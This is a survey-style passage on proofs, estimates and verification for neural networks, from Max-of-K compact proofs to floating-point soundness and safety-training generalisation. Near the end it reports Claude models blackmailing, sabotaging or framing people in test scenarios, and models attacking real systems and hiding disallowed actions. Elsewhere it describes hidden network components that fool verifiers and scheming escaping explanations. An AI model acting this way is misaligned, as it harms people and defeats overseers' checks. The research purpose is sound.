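Ladner and Althoff emphasise that GPT-2's autoencoder lost 95% of the overlap when they rephrased sentences. The other eight stand-ins were more stable. Replacing one word with a synonym changed more than half of the top features only in GPT-2's autoencoder. Rephrasing a sentence changed about half or more of the top features in every stand-in except GPT-2's transcoder.

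These figures come from a search that could choose any point in the box, including combinations of values that no paraphrase produces. In Ladner and Althoff's leading example, the sentence is a question about how someone could "culture a sample", and replacing "someone" with "somebody" is one of the changes that define the box. The search found a state in the box for which all four features about biology dropped out of the top eight. A safety auditor who relied on those features would miss the danger. But the example does not show that the version with "somebody", or any other sentence, removes those features from the top eight.

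A change in the features can also be correct. GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful stand-in should reflect such changes. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured faithfulness by bounding the largest error the stand-in could make in any coordinate within the box. For the first layer of GPT-2, they proved that the autoencoder's error is typically below 1, about as much as the paraphrases changed the model's own state. The error bounds were larger in later layers. Looseness was not the only reason, because their attacks also found larger errors there.

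They then retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer with a method that penalises large errors anywhere in the box, much as certified training does for ordinary networks. This lowered the certified error bound by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell, from 74 to 14, which should make the explanation easier to read.

Yet the explanation was still far from stable. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can exceed its lowest value in the box. Even after retraining, Ladner and Althoff could certify only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features in this way. The median error bound was still about 50, although the boxes typically extended only 0.7 from their centre. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that the autoencoder's error in some coordinate is far larger than the change the paraphrases cause.

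Retraining did not help in every region either. When Ladner and Althoff used boxes of a fixed size instead of the paraphrase boxes, retraining lowered the median bound from 320 to 95 for a radius of 0.1 but raised it from 11 to 30 for a radius of 0.01. Each layer also had its own boxes, so even a perfect result at one layer would not have covered every paraphrase of the original sentence.

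## Proofs and estimates built from mechanistic explanations

Researchers can use a mechanistic explanation to prove something about every input, even if they have tested the explanation only on a sample. If the explanation identifies a large class of inputs that the network treats alike, one calculation can cover the whole class. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed building guarantees this way in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Checking a compact proof, in their sense, takes much less computation than running the network on every input.

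Gross and colleagues tried the idea on a task called Max-of-K, in which a network reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. For K = 4 there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers from different random seeds, each with one layer, one attention head, no perceptron and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the networks got 99.92% of all inputs right.

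The proofs give lower bounds on this accuracy by showing, for particular inputs, that no wrong number can have the highest logit. They therefore also establish what the network cannot output on those inputs.

### How the network finds the largest number

The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, almost regardless of its position or the other numbers. The output path then copies whatever the head attends to by raising that number's logit about 21.7 points above the others. A third path runs directly from the last number to the output and contributes only 2 or 3 points.

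For the input 5, 20, 19, 3, the head puts about 77% of its attention on 20, about 23% on 19, and almost none on the other two. Copying therefore puts 20 roughly 12 points ahead of 19, which is more than the direct path can reverse.

### Covering many inputs at once

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of a network with this architecture, whatever its weights. The second is a record of running the program on the trained weights. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this run.

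The brute-force proof simply runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. To shorten it, consider the inputs (50, 7, 7, 3), (50, 9, 9, 3) and (50, 7, 9, 3), which have the same largest number and the same last number. For a wrong answer to lose, its logit minus the logit of 50 must be negative. This difference is a weighted average with one term for each number in the input, and dividing by the total weight does not affect its sign. Let A be the sum of the undivided terms for 50 and 3, and let f(7) and f(9) be the terms for 7 and 9. If the network gets the first two inputs right, then

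A + 2f(7) < 0 and A + 2f(9) < 0.

Adding the two and halving the result gives A + f(7) + f(9) < 0, so the network gets the third input right as well. (Position has a small effect, so the proof assumes the least favourable order.)

Checking inputs with at most three different numbers is therefore enough. There are fewer than 64³, or about 262,000, ways to choose the largest number, the last number and a third one, so Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic. It proves an accuracy of 95.3% with about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

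The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that larger numbers get more attention. A number 5 below the largest gets about 1/480 as much attention as the largest, so it has little effect on the output, whatever the output path does with it. The proofs group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst effect any of them could have on the output, instead of checking each one.

Such worst cases can be too pessimistic. Suppose a score is f + g, and both parts depend on y. If y is 1, f is 10 and g is 0 or 1. If y is 2, f is 0 and g is 10 or 11. The score is never below 10, but adding the lowest f to the lowest g gives 0, because the two minima use different values of y. Gross and colleagues avoid this by taking the average of g for each y, which is 0.5 or 10.5, and moving it from g to f. The two minima are then 10.5 for f and −0.5 for g, which add up to the correct minimum of 10.

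The table shows the average results for the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |

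The last two proofs use more of the explanation. In the 64-by-64 table of attention scores, nearly every row is the same increasing list of numbers. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so a proof can work with the pattern and bound what is left over. At this size, however, the simplification weakens the result and saves no computation, because the proof still has to multiply out the matrices of the output path in full.

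In all, Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, 100 of them sub-cubic. They also tested the approach on another 604 networks, covering four values of K. The advantage over brute force grows quickly with K. By their formulas, increasing K from four to ten would multiply the computation needed for brute force by about 170 billion, and the main part of the computation for the cubic proof by about six.

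### Structureless noise

Trained weights never match an explanation exactly. The attention table in Max-of-4 is a product of several matrices, each of which consists of a simple pattern and a small remainder with no apparent structure. The remainders stay small when the matrices are multiplied, but a proof that avoids the multiplication has to assume that the remainders combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. When they simplified each matrix separately, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and they could no longer prove anything useful about accuracy.

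For example, a thousand independent errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 0.3, but in the worst case they add up to 10. If the right answer is 5 points ahead, the network is almost certainly right, but the worst-case proof fails. More layers make the problem worse because each layer can enlarge the errors it receives.

A tighter bound on the remainder can greatly improve the guarantee. With a simplified direct path, the sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 63.3%, but only 0.0003% without one of the tricks for bounding the remainder. However, Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why the noise in a network doesn't build up.

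### Modular addition and permutations

The Max-of-K networks have no perceptron. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analyzed a perceptron with 512 neurons, in a network that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11 (70 − 59). The network represents numbers as waves of a few frequencies. Earlier researchers had worked out most of the mechanism but had checked what the perceptron does only by trying all the inputs.

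Yip and colleagues found that each neuron computes roughly the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Together, the neurons approximate an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)).

Here k is the frequency, a and b are the inputs, and c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

This lets us bound the error without trying any inputs. The relevant curve never has a slope above 2, so the height of a rectangle is wrong by at most twice the distance from the point where the neuron evaluates the curve. Adding up these bounds takes one step per neuron and gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. For the four frequencies in the main network, the proved bounds were between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. A naive bound gives 85%,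 so the improvement is modest. The result covers only the perceptron's approximation, so it does not prove that the network cannot output a wrong sum.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proved bounds for whole networks. Their task was to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. There are 120 reorderings and so 14,400 pairs. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer and found that many had learned weights with a particular symmetry. The proof uses it as follows:

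1. Build an idealised network that has the symmetry exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer is ahead in the idealised network. Because of the symmetry, one run settles this for all pairs.
3. For each pair, bound how much the logits of the real network can differ from those of the idealised one.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the difference. The real network must get all of these right.

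Since step 3 measures the distance from the real network, a wrong explanation can make the bound useless but never false. The program took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and for about half it proved nothing. Many of the networks it failed on lacked part of the symmetry. For the 55 networks without such a defect, the accuracy it proved averaged 91.7%.

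An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% every time. Its proponents had supported it with interventions on the network's internal values, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from those interventions on a network that the explanation could not fit. The proofs were therefore a stricter test than the interventions. Wu and colleagues caution that a poor bound is still only weak evidence against an explanation, because the problem may be how the researchers turned it into a proof.

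### Whether short proofs need understanding

Gross and colleagues found that proofs based on less understanding were longer. They measured how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the values that remain free once its assumptions are granted. The count was about 2³⁰ for brute force, 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof and 2¹² or 2¹³ for the sub-cubic ones. They call the relationship between this count and proof length a "suggestive correlation", which seems about right. The two quantities partly measure the same thing, since 2³⁰ is the number of logits in the complete table of network outputs that brute force computes.

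Most of the reduction in computation also has little to do with what the network learned. Going from brute force to the cubic proof cuts the work by a factor of four million, and the argument that three different numbers are enough holds for any weights in this architecture. The researchers did learn from the explanation that assuming the worst order would lower the accuracy proved only slightly. The learned mechanism matters more in the sub-cubic proofs, which cut the work by a further factor of 16 but lower the accuracy proved by 25 percentage points.

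There is better evidence that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. Proofs of the same type, and so of about the same length, proved higher accuracy for networks whose attention table was closer to the simple pattern. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof that covers how the output path does its copying, which was also the part of the network they understood least.

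These results suggest that understanding the mechanism helps, but they do not show that it is necessary. Showing that would require ruling out every short proof that does not use such understanding, which 102 strategies written by people who already knew the mechanism cannot do. Later papers still make the stronger claim. Yip and colleagues write that a meaningful compact bound "necessarily requires" more mechanistic information, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes mechanistic explanations as "generally required for non-vacuous bounds".

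Short proofs without an interpretation exist, such as the linear-programming proof that a token can never rank first and the CROWN proof for the two-neuron network. Both proofs exploit structure in the weights. If that counts as understanding, the claim that short proofs require understanding is nearly true by definition, especially if one measures understanding, as Yip and colleagues do, by how little computation it takes to check the network's behaviour. If understanding means an account that people can read, the claim is false for these small cases and unproven for large networks.

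The Alignment Research Center, which funded the Max-of-K work, does not expect people to be able to read the explanations. Its *Competing with sampling* treats an explanation as a text in some formal language, to be read by an algorithm. The text may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible.

### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) regards provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long run. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard, because a proof has to bound every interaction between the parts of a network, including those that are incidental to its behaviour. For example, it is often hard to prove that noise has no structure, even when it's reasonable to assume so. Most people would guess, without proof, that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros.

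ARC's alternative is the heuristic explanation, which is based on the structure people have pointed out and the assumption that there is no more. This often means treating quantities as independent unless they have a known connection. The result is a best guess that must be revised if someone finds more structure.

Suppose a network's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. ARC points out that a few million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. But this estimate depends on the presumption of independence. If the conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

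ARC also produced a heuristic estimate for the Max-of-K network. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and it comes much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs do.

### Surprise accounting

Explanations that fit are easy to invent, so ARC proposes a way to score them. The score is the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise that remains after accepting it, both measured in bits. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing on a predicted side.

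ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as correctly predicting 256 coin tosses. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Taking this into account adds 1 bit of surprise, because the gate could have been an AND, but lowers the surprise of each TRUE from 1 bit to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half, so the circuit computes "A or not A", which is always true. This explanation relies on 23 coincidences in the choice of gates, at 1 bit each, and leaves no surprise in the outputs.

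| Explanation | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| One half negates the other | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

The two parts of the score correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but they are in the same unit, so one can add them. In this example the best explanation is also a proof. The second explanation removes more than half of the surprise without being a proof. If a network has merely memorised some facts, the best explanation may be a table of those facts.

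### Rare outputs of small language models

Heuristic explanations are most attractive for outputs too rare to show up in a sample. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several ways to estimate the probabilities of such outputs on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew random prompts from eight distributions, such as strings of Spanish tokens, and asked how often a particular token would have the highest logit. Running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts gave them nearly exact probabilities. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

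One approach was importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution that makes the token more likely, then weights each prompt to correct for the change. A prompt that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts for a thousandth as much. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find prompts more likely to produce the token.

The other approach splits the vector that enters the output layer into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part in the sample with every second part. A sample of n runs gives n² artificial vectors, so 65,536 runs would give about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of these vectors for which the token ranks first.

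Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the method based on independence, and both beat ordinary sampling. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens. This adjustment would be impossible for an output whose true frequency nobody can measure. Real catastrophes would also involve more than one token.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second method because it doesn't have to find a prompt that triggers the output. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would find nothing, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of the probability of that output.

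*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of less rare ones and multiplying their probabilities. For instance, nine steps with a probability of one in ten each give a probability of one in a billion. The paper also proposes a new way to score estimates, since underestimates can hide a real danger and overestimates can waste an auditor's time.

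### Doing without samples

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set itself a more definite target, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, this is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the list of its weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The algorithm has to be "mechanistic", so it may never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose there is reason to estimate an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs the algorithm tries. The algorithm may correct its estimate for those 100 inputs, but not for the rest unless an explanation justifies it. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that "mechanistic" still has no clear definition.

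The main published result is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron over normally distributed inputs without running it on any of them. For example, if the input to a single ReLU neuron has a standard normal distribution, the neuron's average output can be calculated exactly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while an average over 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

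For a whole network, their method tracks summary statistics called cumulants. The first two kinds are means and covariances, and the higher ones describe how far a distribution departs from a normal one. The method works forward from the inputs, calculating how each layer changes the cumulants and ignoring those above a chosen order. The ignored cumulants matter less as the layers get wider.

In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, sampling was more accurate in some settings.

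The advantage is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues also estimated the probability that an output neuron's value would exceed 3, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. For probabilities of around two in a million, the typical error was still below 30%, whereas that many samples would almost always contain no such cases.

These results don't yet apply to learned constraints, because the accuracy guarantee is for random weights and training changes weights in ways that are far from random. Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for trained networks will need information about the training process. ARC hopes to record structure as training adds it, partly because somebody could disguise a finished network so that its weights revealed no more than its outputs do. ARC writes in *A Mike's-Eye View* that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example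 of using such structure to improve an estimate.

Even a good explanation might leave out the behaviour that matters. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a discussion on LessWrong, raises this concern about scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. Scheming may have no effect on measured performance, so an explanation of limited size could easily omit it. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC now has much clearer answers to most of the questions raised in the discussion.

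### What an estimate can assure

The cubic proof for Max-of-4 leaves about 790,000 inputs undecided, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong on average. A heuristic estimate gives a better idea of the error rate, which is what matters if inputs arrive at random, but it does not guarantee the answer to any particular input. The proof guarantees the answer for 95.3% of inputs, and the guarantee holds for those inputs even if an attacker chooses among them.

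An estimate can also be useful where a proof gives no bound. If developers can calculate how the estimate changes with the weights, they can train the network to lower it, which can make a catastrophe less likely even if none has ever occurred in a sample. Wu and colleagues give this as their main reason for studying rare events. But no estimate, however low, proves that the network cannot produce the output.

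The theorem guarantees only the estimator's average performance over random networks. If the mean squared error is ε², the estimator's error can exceed 10ε on at most 1% of random networks. A developer who has trained a particular network cannot tell from this whether it would be among the exceptions.

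## When the weights or the arithmetic change

A proof about a trained network usually assumes one exact set of weights and exact arithmetic. But computers round almost every result, and developers often retrain, compress or prune a network after checking it. A forbidden output may still be impossible after such a change, but the old proof no longer shows that it is.

### Rounding and the order of addition

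Single-precision (32-bit) numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so the next one after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ in single precision therefore gives 2²⁴, and 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. In double precision (64-bit), the answer is 1. The order also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in either format.

A network adds up long lists of products in every layer. The order of these additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and on parallel hardware it can vary from run to run. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish the theoretical network, which computes with exact real numbers, from the deployed network, which may have several possible outputs for the same input. A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the theoretical network, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed network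 can produce.

Careful verifiers account for their own rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Suppose such a verifier computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision. The first sum lies between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so the result lies between 0 and 2. This range includes both the exact answer, 1, and the rounded one, 0. But if the verifier subtracts first, it gets exactly 1. That bound is correct for the theoretical network but excludes the 0 that a deployed network would output if it added first.

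Szász and colleagues prove that an interval bound covers the lowest possible output if the verifier adds the numbers in the order that produces that output, and likewise for the highest. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give that order, and they suspect finding it is NP-hard. CROWN has the same weakness, because for a sum of constants it does the same calculation as interval arithmetic.

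To test existing verifiers, researchers hid extra components in a network that recognises handwritten digits. These components respond to the precision or order of the arithmetic, and when triggered they reduce the network's accuracy on the test images from 98.11% to 0.11%. On a graphics processor, one version worked normally when it processed images in batches of ten but failed when it processed the same images one at a time.

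They then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on 100 images:

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

The hardest version never misbehaved in the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so a verifier that misses it has failed only if it must cover every possible order. The precision result is more worrying, because nine of the ten configurations computed in 64 bits and missed behaviour that appears whenever the network runs in 32 bits, a very common format.

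### Honest and malicious weights

Rounding matters much less if nobody has tampered with the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a fast check that certifies a label for every input within a distance ε if

m > L · ε,

where m is the winning label's lead over another label and L, a Lipschitz constant, limits how fast that lead can shrink as the input changes. An existing certifier makes this check in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Murray looked for certificates that were false for the network as it runs in 32-bit arithmetic.

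False certificates exist for all three image classifiers in the study, but in 32-bit arithmetic only for changes to the image with a total size between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit arithmetic, the sizes rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. At the sizes people normally certify for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search starting from the test images found no false certificates in 32-bit arithmetic. Most images pass the check by a margin much larger than the rounding errors.

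Murray then altered the weights so that large internal values cancel exactly in real arithmetic but leave rounding errors when computed. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but the search refuted 24 of those certificates. For a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%, and may have missed others.

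So a buyer who doesn't trust a network's supplier should not rely on a proof that ignores rounding. For an honestly trained classifier of this kind, the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic is probably too small to matter. But Murray's networks are small, and a language model can magnify a rounding error, because one changed token alters the context for every later token.

### Borderline counterexamples

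Rounding also makes it harder to settle disagreements between verifiers. In earlier years, VNN-COMP allowed a counterexample to miss the specification by a small tolerance. A property that holds exactly can still have a counterexample within that tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right.

Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. The input must now meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on the main processor of the evaluation machine the tool's developers chose. If the output is forbidden, the counterexample takes precedence over any reported proof. If the output is allowed but within 0.0001 of being forbidden, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but other tools' proofs stand.

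For example, suppose outputs above 1.5 are forbidden. A counterexample that gives 1.49995 in the organisers' run earns points without overruling any claimed proof, while one that gives 1.50003 overrules them all. If the exact value in the second case were 1.49999, a tool with a correct proof about the theoretical network would lose 150 points because of a rounding error. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such borderline cases remain. Using a fixed software version makes the verdicts reproducible, but another version might give different ones.

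### Making the proof match the machine

One remedy is to demand a larger lead. Murray's improved check requires

m > L · ε + D,

where D is a proven limit on how much rounding could reduce the lead anywhere in the region. It rejected every certificate that the search had refuted, took milliseconds per image and lost few correct certificates, except on CIFAR-10. There, measurements with a higher-precision copy of the network recovered most of the loss. By comparison, the older verifier GPUPoly, which also allows for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of five image models in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that produced these results is separate, unverified code, and it handles only simple ReLU networks.

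Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem of order because it stores every number as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths, so additions are exact unless the total gets too large for the format. Multiplications still round, but the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention this as a route to practical soundness. Another is a deterministic system that always performs the same operations in the same order, with a verifier that follows that order and the same rounding rules.

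According to *TAO* (2025), libraries that always give reproducible results, and systems that log rounding decisions so that another machine can replay them, are considerably slower and take a lot of engineering work. *TAO* instead accepts a result if it lies within a tolerance for each operation. Only the tolerances that come from proven error limits could support a guarantee, because the others come from measured errors.

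Verifying the program code itself would account for precision, order of operations and rounding together. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general software verifiers on 912 problems written in C. One involves the function x/(1 + |x|), which always increases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger x.

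On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the problems and wrong ones on 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and the largest network had only 170,000 parameters. This approach is therefore far from replacing the specialised verifiers, although Manino and colleagues found that most tools improved considerably between 2023 and 2024.

### Compressing and pruning

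Changing the weights also changes the theoretical network, and the architecture alone can't guarantee a learned constraint, which holds for some weights and fails for others. A few guarantees still hold, such as those from a mask in the decoder. An unargmaxable token also stays unargmaxable if retraining changes only the layers before the output layer, and even some changes to the output layer preserve this property. In the earlier example with four tokens at the corners of a square, the fifth token's vector can move anywhere inside the square, and the token will still never have the single highest score.

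Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. With 8 bits, a weight between −1 and 1 has 256 possible values about 0.0078 apart, so rounding moves it by at most 0.0039. In a neuron with 4,096 inputs, all equal to 1, these errors typically shift the total by about 0.14 if they are independent, but the worst case is a shift of 16. With 4 bits, both shifts are 17 times larger.

A proof that covers every possible rounding error has to allow for the worst case, however unlikely, as with the noise in the Max-of-K networks. The developer can do better by verifying the 8-bit network directly, since its weights are known.

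Pruning removes connections by setting their weights to zero. Two removals that are harmless separately can be harmful together, so testing each one separately is not enough. In the two-neuron network from the section on verifiers, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) never exceeds 1.5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Removing either negative connection alone leaves a network that outputs the larger of the two inputs, so y is at most 1. Removing both gives y = x₁ + x₂, which exceeds the 1.5 bound at (1, 1), where y is 2.

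These examples show how a constraint can fail, but not how often safety training fails in real language models. Von Strauss's finding that coarse rounding can make prompts indistinguishable doesn't settle this either, since a model could lose some information about a prompt and still refuse a dangerous request.

### Further training

The 2026 evidence on further training is encouraging but limited. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a small Claude model on documents about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better answers. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage over a version that was not, and their behaviour continued to improve.

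However, the reinforcement learning tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, so they encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. Training for an unrelated goal would be a harder test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known problems, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

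A model can also stop producing an output without losing the ability to produce it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A low score on a test of that knowledge is therefore poor evidence that the model will still fail after more training.

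### Certifying a region of weights

A proof can cover many networks if it treats the weights as ranges. In the two-neuron network, let both negative weights lie anywhere between −1 and −0.25. ReLU only bends upwards and the output adds the two neurons, so y is largest at one of the four corners of the input square. At (0, 0) it is 0, and at (1, 0) and (0, 1) it is 1. At (1, 1) each neuron is at most 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so y is at most 1.5, and the claim holds for every network with weights in this range.

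A developer can now retrain the network and keep the guarantee. If a training step moves one of the weights to −0.1, the program sets it to −0.25, the nearest permitted value. The guarantee doesn't depend on the training data or the reason for the update. But the permitted region leaves out some safe networks, including both networks with a single connection removed.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025) search for the largest connected region of weights that they can certify, then confine updates to it in this way. In tests that included fine-tuning foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks, the method preserved earlier abilities at least as well as methods without a guarantee. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Its specification lists the unsafe actions in each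 situation, and the agent can keep learning as long as its weights stay in the certified region.

Depth is a serious obstacle because *SafeAdapt* calculates its bounds with intervals, which get looser with every layer and shrink the region it can certify. An older method, in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021), gives each weight an interval and reuses the verification result while the weights stay inside, but wider intervals produce weaker bounds and may prove nothing. Model size is also a problem because tiny permitted changes to thousands of weights can add up to a large change in the output, as the neuron with 4,096 inputs illustrates. Unless the bounds also allow for rounding during the calculation, a certificate for a region of weights applies only to networks computed with exact arithmetic.

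### Reusing an old proof

If an update takes the network outside the region, or if there is no region, the developer needs a new proof but may be able to reuse work from the old one. A branch-and-bound verifier splits the problem into cases and records the splits in a tree. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) introduces IVAN, a tool that removes the splits that helped little and tries the rest on the updated network. The verifier still has to prove the property in every case, so a poor choice of splits wastes time but doesn't make the result false.

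IVAN was up to 43 times faster than verifying from scratch, with a geometric mean speedup of 2.4 times. It therefore helps most with networks that a verifier could already handle, and does not help with language models for which the verifier cannot complete a first proof.

*MUC-G4* (2025) uses a similar approach after quantisation or pruning. When a solver proves that no counterexample exists, it can often identify a small set of constraints that contradict one another, which may involve only a few neurons. If those neurons behave much the same after compression, the same contradiction may guide the proof for the compressed network. This is not guaranteed, particularly if pruning removes one of those neurons.

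### From one situation to another

A learned constraint can also fail while the weights stay the same, because training taught the model to avoid some behaviour only in situations like those in the training data. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of additional training and measured how often it misbehaved:

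| Additional training | Misbehaviour in the scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with replies that discuss ethics and values | About 3% |
| A larger set of those, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% or less |

The advice is the most interesting of these because in the training data a user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it, whereas in the test the model can act. Yet training on the advice worked as well as training on scenarios that closely resembled the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also gave the best overall result in a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial, as the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its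 constitution.

Training on scenarios like the test improved the test score without a matching improvement in the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

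Models have also misbehaved outside fictional scenarios. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic's interpretability team now puts considerable effort into finding the causes, including what in the context led a model to act as it did. These incidents are a reason not to infer good behaviour everywhere from a low failure rate in one set of scenarios, though they do not measure how far any particular training carries over. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that even Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% in these scenarios does not guarantee safety elsewhere.

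### Whether explanations last longer than proofs

In the two-neuron network, a small change to a weight can break the explanation but not the proof, even though the explanation describes a general pattern rather than exact numbers. The explanation is that the two neurons are never active together. If one of the negative weights moves from −1 to −0.9, both neurons can be active when one input is 1 and the other 0.95. The certificate for the region still applies, and y still never exceeds 1. A looser explanation, that the neurons are rarely active together and y is close to the distance between the inputs, would still hold but would not by itself prove that y never exceeds 1.

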